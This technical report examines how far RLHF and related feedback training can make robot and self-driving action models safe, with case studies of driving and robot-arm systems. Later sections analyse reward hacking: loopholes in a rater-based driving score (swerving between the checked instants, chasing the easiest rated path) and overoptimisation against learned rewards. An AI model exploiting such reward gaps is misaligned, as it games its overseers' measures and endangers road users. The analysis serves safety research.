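# Limits of RLHF and instruction tuning for the safety of robots and self-driving cars

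## What are RLHF, instruction tuning and action models, and what counts as a safety guarantee?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model then trains to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Instruction tuning, which is simpler and usually comes first, trains the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. Both methods became famous through chatbots. Engineers now apply them to models that move robot arms and drive cars, where a bad output can break something or hurt someone, and it is not obvious how much safety the methods can provide there.

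A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to its next action. In this report, the function is a trained network. An action model is any learned model whose output moves a robot or a vehicle.

### How RLHF works

The modern form of RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward formula.

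The recipe for text was the one that spread. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They started with instruction tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next came the comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses make 36). These pairs train the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

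P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The predicted chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

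The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons establish which of two responses is better but not whether either is acceptable. If both clips show a robot arm hitting a bystander, the one with the gentler blow still gets the higher score. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

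In the last step the model writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the model towards responses that score well. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves general language skill, training seeks to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π_ref the instruction-tuned model it started from. E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those that people compared. It also stops the policy from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

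Raters preferred the trained model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

Later methods shorten the procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the best policy for the objective above has an exact form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

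A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the reward and the KL penalty but drops the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Instead, it samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper) and compares each output's reward with the group's average.

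RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that bases rewards on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### From an instruction to a movement

Most of the action models discussed here are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and an instruction and produce actions or a planned path. Their builders start with a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text, and attach a component that outputs motion. Most VLA models then learn by imitation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual data as recorded demonstrations, each paired with a sentence such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl". Training is instruction tuning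 with actions in place of written replies, and it raises the probability of the demonstrated action, given the sentence and what the robot has observed so far.

A recent large example is *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters. This backbone turns camera images and the instruction into a long list of internal features, without writing any text. A smaller network, the action head, takes these features and the robot's state and generates a "chunk" of commands. In one simulated benchmark, a chunk holds 16 commands, and the robot carries out eight of them before it looks again and replans. Training on robot demonstrations changes only the action side, and the backbone's weights stay fixed.

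Models turn features into motion in several ways. Some cut each movement into discrete tokens and output them one after another, as a language model does with words. This reuses existing software but gets slower as the number of tokens grows. Others predict the numerical commands directly. Diffusion and flow-matching heads start from random noise and refine it into a smooth movement. The head in ScaleVLA is trained on demonstrations blended with noise and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, it follows that direction in four steps. All the main approaches remain in use, and *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares one token-based head, one regression head and two flow-matching heads.

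A driving model has the same general layout but different inputs and outputs. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) reports that the inputs can include cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and the car's own speed and steering angle, and that the language may be a route, a traffic rule or a request such as "overtake the truck when safe". A manipulation model typically commands the motion of a hand or of joints. Some driving models similarly output steering, throttle and brake commands, but more commonly they output a trajectory, meaning the vehicle's path over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller then steers the car along it. (In robotics generally, a trajectory is any sequence of states and actions.) This matters for safety because other software can inspect a planned path before the car follows it.

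### What changes when the output is an action

A physical action can be irreversible. A filter can delete a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, and a reader can ignore one the filter misses. But Li and colleagues point out that if a surgical tool is misapplied, no filter can correct it afterward.

Actions also have deadlines. A one-second delay is a minor annoyance in a chatbot, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. ScaleVLA takes a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk in simulation, with four high-end processors, and 384 milliseconds on a real robot. Smaller models are faster but still slow for motor control. In the robot experiments of *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), each command lasted 20 milliseconds and the model took 76 to 97 milliseconds to compute a chunk, not counting network delay.

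*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that chunks exist partly to spread the model's computing time over many commands. The robot must still either stop and wait for each new chunk or keep moving while the model computes. If it keeps moving, some of the new commands may be out of date when they arrive, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes. In the 2025 experiments, adding another 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay made robots that averaged overlapping chunks oscillate so strongly that they triggered their protective stop. Any safety check that runs before the action uses some of the same limited time.

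The third difference is that an action helps to determine the next input. In the standard text version of RLHF, as Lambert sets it out, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer and the episode ends. The answer has no influence on the next prompt. For a robot, the probability of a whole trajectory is a long product:

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

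Each s is a state of the world and each a is an action. The factors that begin with p describe physics and the behavior of other people. The standard text set-up omits the factors that determine how one state leads to the next. Those factors also apply when a language model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, so the contrast is only with single replies.

The same distinction applies to testing. In an open-loop test, the evaluator feeds the model a recording and measures how close its plan comes to what the recorded driver did. The next frame is the same whatever the model proposes. In a closed-loop test, the model acts, in a simulator or on the road, and must respond to the results. Drifting ten centimetres towards the kerb slightly lowers the model's score in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the model must then steer from ten centimetres nearer the kerb.

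### Four strengths of safety claim

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and much of the confusion goes away once the claims have numbers. In rising order of ambition:

1. The system behaves better on average, on some test, than it did before or than a rival does.
2. The expected cost of its behaviour stays below a limit, under some definition of cost, such as one point per collision.
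3. Its failure rate lies below a stated bound, with a stated statistical confidence.
4. It does not fail in any case that a stated model of the world covers.

The list adapts three levels from *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021). At the lowest level, the designer only encourages safe behaviour, either by penalising unsafe behaviour or by keeping an expected cost below a threshold. The list separates these two methods into strengths 1 and 2 because constrained training, a variant of reinforcement learning with an explicit cost limit, aims at the threshold. The middle level requires a safety condition to hold with at least a given probability. Strength 3 also takes into account how well the data support that probability. The top level requires the condition to hold at every moment.

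A claim of strength 1 is only as reliable as the test behind it. ScaleVLA completed 96.1% of tasks on a standard simulated benchmark, but 45.1% when Yu and colleagues altered the objects or surroundings without retraining it. It beat every smaller model on both averages, so the claim that it is better than its rivals still holds, but neither average measures harm.

Strength 2 limits an average over many runs. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, a car complies whether it collides once on one trip in a hundred or ten times on one trip in a thousand.

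For strength 3, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to step in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that bound can be calculated if failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, which makes the chance of seeing none in n miles e^(−λn). A car with a true rate of one per million miles would have a 37% chance of a clean record, so the record supports the bound with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, it supports a bound of three failures per million miles. The calculation also assumes that future driving conditions resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they might not, for example because human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

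Strength 4 requires a proof, which the same paper builds from a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. A proof that a car never hits the vehicle ahead might assume some minimum braking force, and it would no longer apply on ice, where that assumption fails. More generally, Brunke and colleagues note that guarantees can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. A higher-numbered strength is therefore not always more useful. A proof about a poor model of traffic may be less useful than data from a hundred million well-recorded miles.

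RLHF optimises for strength 1, because it maximises average reward, and in an average many small gains can outweigh one disaster. Suppose a change to a robot's policy earns 0.02 extra points on each of 999 runs and loses 10 points on the thousandth, when the arm strikes someone. Total reward rises by almost 10, so the objective favours the change. A much larger loss would reverse that, but human comparisons are a poor measure of large gaps in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5 points predicts that 99.3% of raters will agree and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%, and these rates are too close to distinguish with a few dozen ratings.

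The KL penalty is not a safety limit either. It penalizes the policy for departing from its starting behaviour, whether that behaviour was careful or reckless. In the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues use, the new probability of an action is the old one times an exponential of a finite number, which is never zero, so any action the starting policy could take remains possible. With β at 0.1, an action that scores one point below an alternative that was equally likely before training becomes about 22,000 times less likely than it. That is a big improvement, but a robot that faced the same choice three times a second would make 22,000 decisions in about two hours. Real training may not reach the exact solution, and a robot that always takes its most probable action will avoid many rare ones, but neither fact puts a bound on the risk.

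A model trained with RLHF can still meet a stronger standard. If feedback makes a car's failures rarer, and its developer then records enough miles, the developer can make a claim of strength 3 about that car. The evidence for the claim is the recorded miles, which the developer would need with any training method.

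## How is feedback training applied to robots and cars?

RLHF for text depends on people who can read two answers and pick the better one. A planned path is harder to judge because it is a list of positions over a few seconds, half a metre can decide whether it is safe, and much depends on what other road users do next. Developers have largely kept the reinforcement learning and changed the source of the reward. The systems below differ mainly in who or what supplies that reward.

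### Feedback from drivers who took over

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe TrajHF, a system developed with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They argue that imitation learning tends to reproduce the most common behaviour in its data, so a model may wait behind a slow cyclist even if its passenger would rather overtake. TrajHF shifts the model towards a chosen driving style, which was "aggressive" in the experiments.

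Most driving has no particular style, so the team first had to find the moments that do. Searching by hand was too slow, so they used takeovers, in which a human driver takes control from the automated system. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which helped them write rules and train models to find similar situations in a much larger pool of recordings. Other rules pick out the key frame, where the driver starts to change speed or direction, and inspectors check a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 were used for training.

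The planner is a diffusion model that proposes eight points covering the next four seconds. For each recorded scene it generates eight candidate paths, and each candidate earns a reward based on how close it comes to the path the human drove:

R = −0.5 · (average distance from the human path) − 0.5 · (distance between the two end points)

GRPO then makes the candidates that score above their group's average more likely. A second term, the cloning loss, trains the model to keep producing the paths it would have produced before tuning. It serves much the same purpose as the KL penalty in the text version. Without it, a small dataset and a crude reward could damage the model's general driving.

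TrajHF's training differs from RLHF as Christiano and colleagues introduced it because it uses no reward model and no human comparisons. People supply the driven path and help to identify it as aggressive, and a formula calculates the reward.

Reinforcement learning worked better than ordinary supervised tuning on the same clips. On held-out aggressive clips, it cut the average distance from the human path by 25%, compared with 16% for supervised tuning. On ordinary clips, it cut the distance by 13%, while supervised tuning increased it by 18%. But after reinforcement learning, the model's candidate paths resembled one another more, and the best of them was further from the human path than before.

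Distance is a poor measure of style, so Li, Ren and colleagues also asked five professional annotators to compare paths without knowing which model had produced them. The annotators judged the model tuned with reinforcement learning at least as good as the untuned one in 75% of cases, against 65% for the supervised version. These figures include ties, so two identical models compared with each other would both score 100%, and it is more informative to look at how often annotators preferred the untuned model. They did so in 25% of cases against the reinforcement learning version and 35% against the supervised one. The researchers had hand-picked the 199 test scenes because the untuned model missed the desired style in them.

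Annotators chose the path that better fitted the style, which can be the riskier one. In one of the paper's examples, vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is approaching in the opposite lane. The untuned model tends to follow behind the road users, while the tuned model crosses into the oncoming lane to pass them, which Li, Ren and colleagues describe as more aggressive and efficient. The manoeuvre may have been safe, but the results for the tuned model include no collision rate, so they don't show whether it was.

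The paper's headline result is a score of 93.95 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against fixed safety and comfort rules. The score came from a separate experiment without Li Auto's data, in which the planner generated 100 candidates and a selection step chose one. It is evidence that the planner is good. Because the experiment didn't use the style data, the score is not evidence that TrajHF respects planning constraints while adopting an aggressive style, although the paper's conclusion cites it as such.

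### Preferences from a simulator

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explicitly target safety in *DriveDPO*. They point out that TrajHF does not, and that distance from a human path is a poor measure of danger. If a human driver brakes hard and stops just behind the car in front, a distance measure penalises a harmless plan that stops two metres earlier as much as one that stops two metres later and crashes.

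DriveDPO therefore adds the NavSim score, which comes from simulating each path forward from a recorded scene. Other traffic does not react to the car. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, a plan that gets zero on either gets zero overall.

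The model chooses among 8,192 standard paths that the researchers extracted from human driving. In the first stage of training, each path has a target probability that combines its similarity to the human path with its simulated score. With the paper's weights, the formula reduces to

target ∝ similarity^0.1 × score

This puts most of the weight on the rules. A path with half the score of another needs 1,024 times the similarity to compensate.

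The second stage is DPO, in which a training program chooses the preferred and rejected examples without a person comparing them. The model samples 1,024 paths for a scene, and the program picks the one with the highest combined target as the preferred example. For the rejected example, it picks the path closest to the human's among those scoring below 0.3 out of 1. Such a path looks human but is dangerous, a kind of mistake that imitation learning tends to miss.

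DPO raised the overall NavSim score from 88.8 to 90.0, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The collision component rose from 97.9 to 98.5, drivable-area compliance from 97.3 to 98.1, and time to collision from 93.6 to 94.8. The overall score also depended on the choice of rejected path, and pairing the best path with the worst gave only 89.3.

Human driving was still useful, because rules and human paths each made up for a weakness in the other. When Shang and colleagues trained the first stage on rules alone, the car made more progress, but its collision score fell to 95.3, compared with 97.9 for rules and human paths together. Training on human paths alone gave a collision score of 97.6 but a score of only 91.2 for staying within the drivable area.

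These results are limited because NavSim supplied both the training signal and the test. The model was also tested on a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, where it drove 220 short routes in closed loop. DriveDPO completed 30.62% of them within the time limit and without a violation, and the best rival in the comparison completed 30.00%, a difference of about one route. The paper gives no Bench2Drive result for the model before DPO, so the closed-loop effect of preference training is unknown. Shang and colleagues say that a predefined score cannot capture every risk, and that the simulator's accuracy and the design of its rules limit their preference data.

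### A model that grades explanations

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for example that it will move right to avoid construction barriers. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to improve the explanation and make the driving match it.

The model first learns by imitation from 700,000 video segments with reference explanations. People verified around a tenth of the explanations, and large models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Reinforcement learning then uses GRPO with three rewards:

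- A large reasoning model compares the new explanation with the reference and gives it a grade from 0 to 5. It checks whether the two describe the same driving decision and whether the causes are right.
- A program translates the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the explanation. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
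- A formula scores the path itself. It penalises distance from the human path, collisions with surrounding obstacles, and jerky motion.

A car can earn full marks for consistency while driving badly. If it explains that it will accelerate through a crossing and then does so, the explanation and the action match. The separate rewards are meant to cover for one another, and the first version of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) shows how far they do. It reports results for a small model with half a billion parameters, tested on recorded scenes:

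| Training | Explanation grade (0–5) | Explanation matches action | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + explanation reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + explanation and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them much better, but the driving matched them less often. The consistency reward fixed this mismatch, though close encounters with other road users stayed near 6%. That rate fell sharply only with the third reward, which penalises collisions directly. Having a judge grade text, the part of the training most like RLHF for a chatbot, therefore seems to have contributed rather little to safety, and less than the simple rule about collisions.

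The latest version of the paper, from January 2026, reports that reinforcement learning improved explanation quality by 45% and consistency by 37%. In the breakdown above, those are the gains for the model without the third reward. With all three rewards, the gains are slightly smaller, at 42% and 34%, but that seems worthwhile for far fewer close encounters.

The same version reports 35% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. The article *Training Cars to Reason* gives the underlying rates as 17% and 11% of 75 scenarios, or roughly 13 scenarios against 8. The first version instead reported a 25% drop in close encounters and a 35% drop in driving off the road. Both versions compare the model with one that plans paths without explanations, so the results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also report a successful test on city streets, with the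 model taking 99 milliseconds per plan.

NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists scores of 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50 for the three models in AlpaSim, the company's closed-loop simulator. The Alpamayo-R1 paper defines this score as the average number of kilometres between incidents, meaning close encounters or driving off the road. The margins of error for the two newer models overlap. The newest also has a larger backbone, more training data and a wider camera view, so its score is weak evidence of the value of feedback training.

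NVIDIA describes these models as teachers that stay in the cloud, which developers use to train smaller models for customers' cars. A developer would have to measure the smaller model's safety separately, because it may copy the larger one well on ordinary roads but badly in rare situations.

### Training in closed loop

TrajHF, DriveDPO and Alpamayo-R1 learn in open loop, from single plans for recorded moments. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) introduced AlpaGym, which trains the model on whole simulated drives.

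Each drive typically lasts about 20 seconds and takes place in a 3D reconstruction of a real street. AlpaSim renders what the car's cameras would see, the model plans a path, and a controller starts to follow it. The simulator then moves the car and renders new images from its new position. A learned traffic model controls other road users, who can brake or swerve in response to the car. In the closed-loop tests of the original Alpamayo-R1, other road users only repeated their recorded movements. When the drive ends, AlpaGym computes a reward and updates the model, using GRPO by default. A small steering error that grows over several seconds can now affect the reward, which was not possible when training stopped at the first plan.

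The reward is a formula that an engineer writes. A tutorial by NVIDIA suggests this starting point:

reward = progress − 10 · collision − 5 · off-road − 0.01 · (distance from the recorded path)

NVIDIA calls the formula intentionally simple and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. The penalty for a collision is the same as for leaving the road twice, and the formula does not distinguish between hitting a traffic cone and hitting a child. Unlike constrained training methods such as SafeVLA, it also sets no limit on the expected penalty from collisions.

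The tutorial explains how to run the training but does not measure how much it improves driving. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) provides better closed-loop evidence from another model. It reports that reinforcement learning halved the share of AlpaSim scenarios in which the car left the road, from 24% to 12%, a lower rate than either Alpamayo model in the comparison. The at-fault score, which excludes close encounters that were not the car's fault, rose from 0.27 to 0.37. These are substantial gains from feedback that involved a simulator, but a car that leaves the road in about one in eight difficult scenarios is still far from safe. The paper also recommends interpreting AlpaSim scores alongside progress and safety events.

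### Preferences and corrections for robot arms

A robot arm, unlike a car, can usually attempt a task many times and do little harm when it fails. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses such attempts to build preference pairs. A vision-language model divides a task into stages, such as grasping an object and placing it, and identifies the points in the scene that matter. A large model then generates cost functions for each stage, for instance one that rises as the gripper nears an obstacle. Each attempt's score combines these costs with whether the task succeeded and how probable the attempt was under the robot's current policy. High-scoring attempts become the preferred examples and low-scoring ones the rejected examples.

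GRAPE applies DPO to the whole attempt. This is possible without a model of physics, because DPO uses only the ratio between the new policy's probability for an attempt and the old policy's. The factors that describe how the world responds are the same in both, so they cancel:

p_new(attempt) / p_old(attempt) = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

Developers can change the costs to favour speed, success or safety. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that collisions fell by more than a third when the costs favoured safety. As in DriveDPO, the preferences come from computed scores, but here the robot has carried out both attempts being compared.

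People play a more direct part in training π*0.6, a VLA model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. An operator watches the robot work and takes over by remote control when it starts to make a mistake. These corrections show the robot how to recover from mistakes it actually makes, which clean demonstrations seldom do. Training combines the corrections with ordinary demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, which people label as successes or failures.

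A second network learns from this data to predict how far the robot is from finishing the task, with a large penalty for failure. If an action leads to a better outcome than the network predicted, the training program tags it as good, as it does all human corrections. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with their tags, and at run time the engineers give it the "good" tag so that it produces good actions. Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate, and that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

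Halving failures matters for safety when a failure means a spilled hot drink. But the reward depends on whether the robot finishes the task and how soon. A robot that knocks a bystander's arm and still delivers the coffee on time loses no reward unless the operator steps in or someone labels the attempt a failure. The people are there to make that judgement, so much depends on what they are instructed to count as a failure.

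### How much of the feedback is human?

Every system here uses human behaviour somewhere, usually as a recorded path or demonstration. Fewer use human judgement, though people help select TrajHF's clips and label the robot's attempts at Physical Intelligence. In DriveDPO, AlpaGym and GRAPE, programs compute the scores during training, and in Alpamayo-R1 a model grades explanations against references written mostly by other models. People have rated driving paths directly, for example in a Waymo dataset, but none of the rewards described above relies on such ratings.

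Developers automate labelling partly because of the human work it would otherwise require. DriveDPO's first stage needs a score for each of 8,192 paths in each of about 103,000 training scenes. That is more than 800 million scores, far more than people could supply. NVIDIA now offers a program that writes driving explanations with no human annotation, and says that labelling with Alpamayo 2 Super takes days instead of months.

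If two paths are both dangerous, a simulator can apply rules that mark both as collisions, while a human comparison records only which path the rater preferred. The simulator also produces the same result each time, which human raters do not. Computed feedback is probably the better choice for hazards that are easy to define and simulate, such as leaving the road, and it produced the largest safety gains described above.

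More ratings help when human raters disagree at random, but if a simulator gets the grip of a wet road wrong, or a formula omits the risk to a child hidden behind a parked van, every one of those 800 million scores can share the mistake. Reinforcement learning may then exploit it, a problem known as reward hacking. Model judges raise a similar worry, because a model that writes the reference explanations and a model that grades against them may have the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's assessments of automatically written explanations with human assessments and found 92% agreement. That is reassuring about typical scenes, but the rare scenes that matter most for safety contribute very little to that average.

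Another advantage of written rules is that outsiders can inspect them. Anyone can read NVIDIA's sample formula and object that the penalty for a collision should be higher than 10. It is much harder to find out what trade-off a few dozen raters had in mind. But a rater who sees a car pass too close to a child can object even if nobody planned for that case, whereas a formula penalises it only if one of its terms applies.

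## What can a reward learned from human judgements miss?

Some developers ask people to rate driving directly, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has published its method. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling near the car. For the validation and test recordings, trained raters scored three possible paths for the car.

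Xu and colleagues wanted human ratings because fixed rules work badly in such scenes. A collision rule depends on the position and future path of every object, which are hard to establish for a flock of birds. A rule against leaving the road penalises a car that swerves partly off it to avoid an accident, even when that is the best thing to do.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

The raters first find the moment when the danger becomes visible. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12, and the raters pick three, including at least one good one. They can watch the camera footage and move back and forth in time to see how each path would have fitted with other road users' actions.

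Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults. On the basic scale, a collision therefore loses a path 2 points, the same as a late reaction or a needless brake followed by a needless lane change.

The Rater Feedback Score extends these ratings to new paths that nobody has rated. A program compares the new path with each rated path at two instants, three and five seconds ahead, and computes

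score = rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here m is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance, measured in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. At three seconds, a car that started at 40 km/h or more may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and up to 1 metre to the side. The limits are wider at five seconds and narrower at low speeds. A path within the limits gets the full rating, and a path at twice the limit gets a tenth of it. The program keeps the best score among the three rated paths, averages the scores for three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

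Developers already use this score as a reward. Xu and colleagues report that the driving model Poutine scored 7.99 after training on it with GRPO, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the human path (as in TrajHF), scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues think the better reward is the main reason reinforcement learning helped Poutine more, though the two models also learned from different data.

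### Two loopholes in the score

A score that works well as a test can work badly as a reward, because training reinforces anything that raises the score. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, examined the scoring formula and identified two ways a model could exploit it.

The reward scores a path at only two instants, so the path could swing towards the kerb at four seconds and return by five without lowering its score. The reward also counts only the best match among the rated paths. A model can therefore learn to match whichever highly rated path is easiest to reach in the training scenes, which may not help it in new ones.

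Lu and colleagues changed the training reward to close both loopholes. They check the path at every second from one to five, and they replace the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

reward = Σ weight × rating × closeness, where weight ∝ exp(0.3 × rating)

Suppose the raters gave 10, 7 and 4 points to three very different paths. A model that copies one of them exactly earns 10, 7 or 4 under the original score and about 6.4, 1.8 or 0.4 under the new one. The second-best path's score falls from 70% of the best path's to 28%, so the model has much less incentive to choose it.

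Training with the repaired reward raised the model's score on 100 held-out scenes from 7.70 to 8.21. Training with the original reward raised it to 7.99, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the repair. For comparison, the paths that human drivers took score 8.13 on the labelled scenes. The gains are substantial, but Lu and colleagues used the same 100 scenes to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly inflates all the results.

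Adding the extra instants without the new weighting gave 7.97, no better than the original. But the test scores the model only at three and five seconds, so it cannot show whether the model still swerves in between.

One variant of the method went wrong even with the repaired reward. During training, it sampled all its paths for a scene from a single predicted manoeuvre, such as "accelerate" or "turn left". Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on held-out scenes peaked at 7.86 and then fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, but it could also be ordinary overfitting, as there were only 338 training scenes. In either case, the developers could not have detected the problem from the training score alone.

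### Why more optimisation can make results worse

The same pattern has been found in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised outputs against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the gold model.

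The gold score first rose and then fell. They tested reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. For best-of-n, the curve was

gold score = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and optimising past that point lowers the gold score. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

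In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Dropping the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods.

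How much do more ratings help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that neither the starting policy nor the choice of comparisons depends on them. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth.

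The results of their experiments with language models, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, closely fit a curve of this shape. A plain logarithm fit almost as well in several settings, but returns diminish quickly under both curves. Developers can also use the formula as a practical rule for setting the KL budget, letting it grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

All this work measures average quality, not the frequency of rare accidents.

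### What a KL budget permits

Even when a KL penalty or limit keeps a policy close to its starting point, some chance of a rare accident remains, and the maximum chance can be calculated.

Suppose the starting policy causes a certain accident on one trip in a million. Call this probability q, and call the probability after training p. The way to reach p with the least KL is to multiply the probability of every trajectory that contains the accident by one factor, and the probability of every other trajectory by another. The KL divergence then depends on just two outcomes, accident and no accident:

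KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

With q at one in a million and p at 0.095, the first term is 1.09 and the second is −0.09, for a total of 1 nat (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms). A budget of 1 nat over whole trips therefore lets the accident rate rise from one trip in a million to about 9.5% of trips.

The bound allows this probability, but the actual one can be much lower, as best-of-n sampling shows. Picking the best of six paths uses almost the same budget, 0.96 nats by the formula that Gao and colleagues use, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. But the program can only pick an accident if one of the six paths contains it, so the probability cannot exceed six in a million.

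Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the exact solution for the KL-penalised objective, with β at 0.1 as before, the accident's probability rises to 9.5% if the reward model scores it about 1.2 points above everything else. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this scoring error. If a developer checked the reward model on 10,000 trips by the starting policy, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them included the accident.

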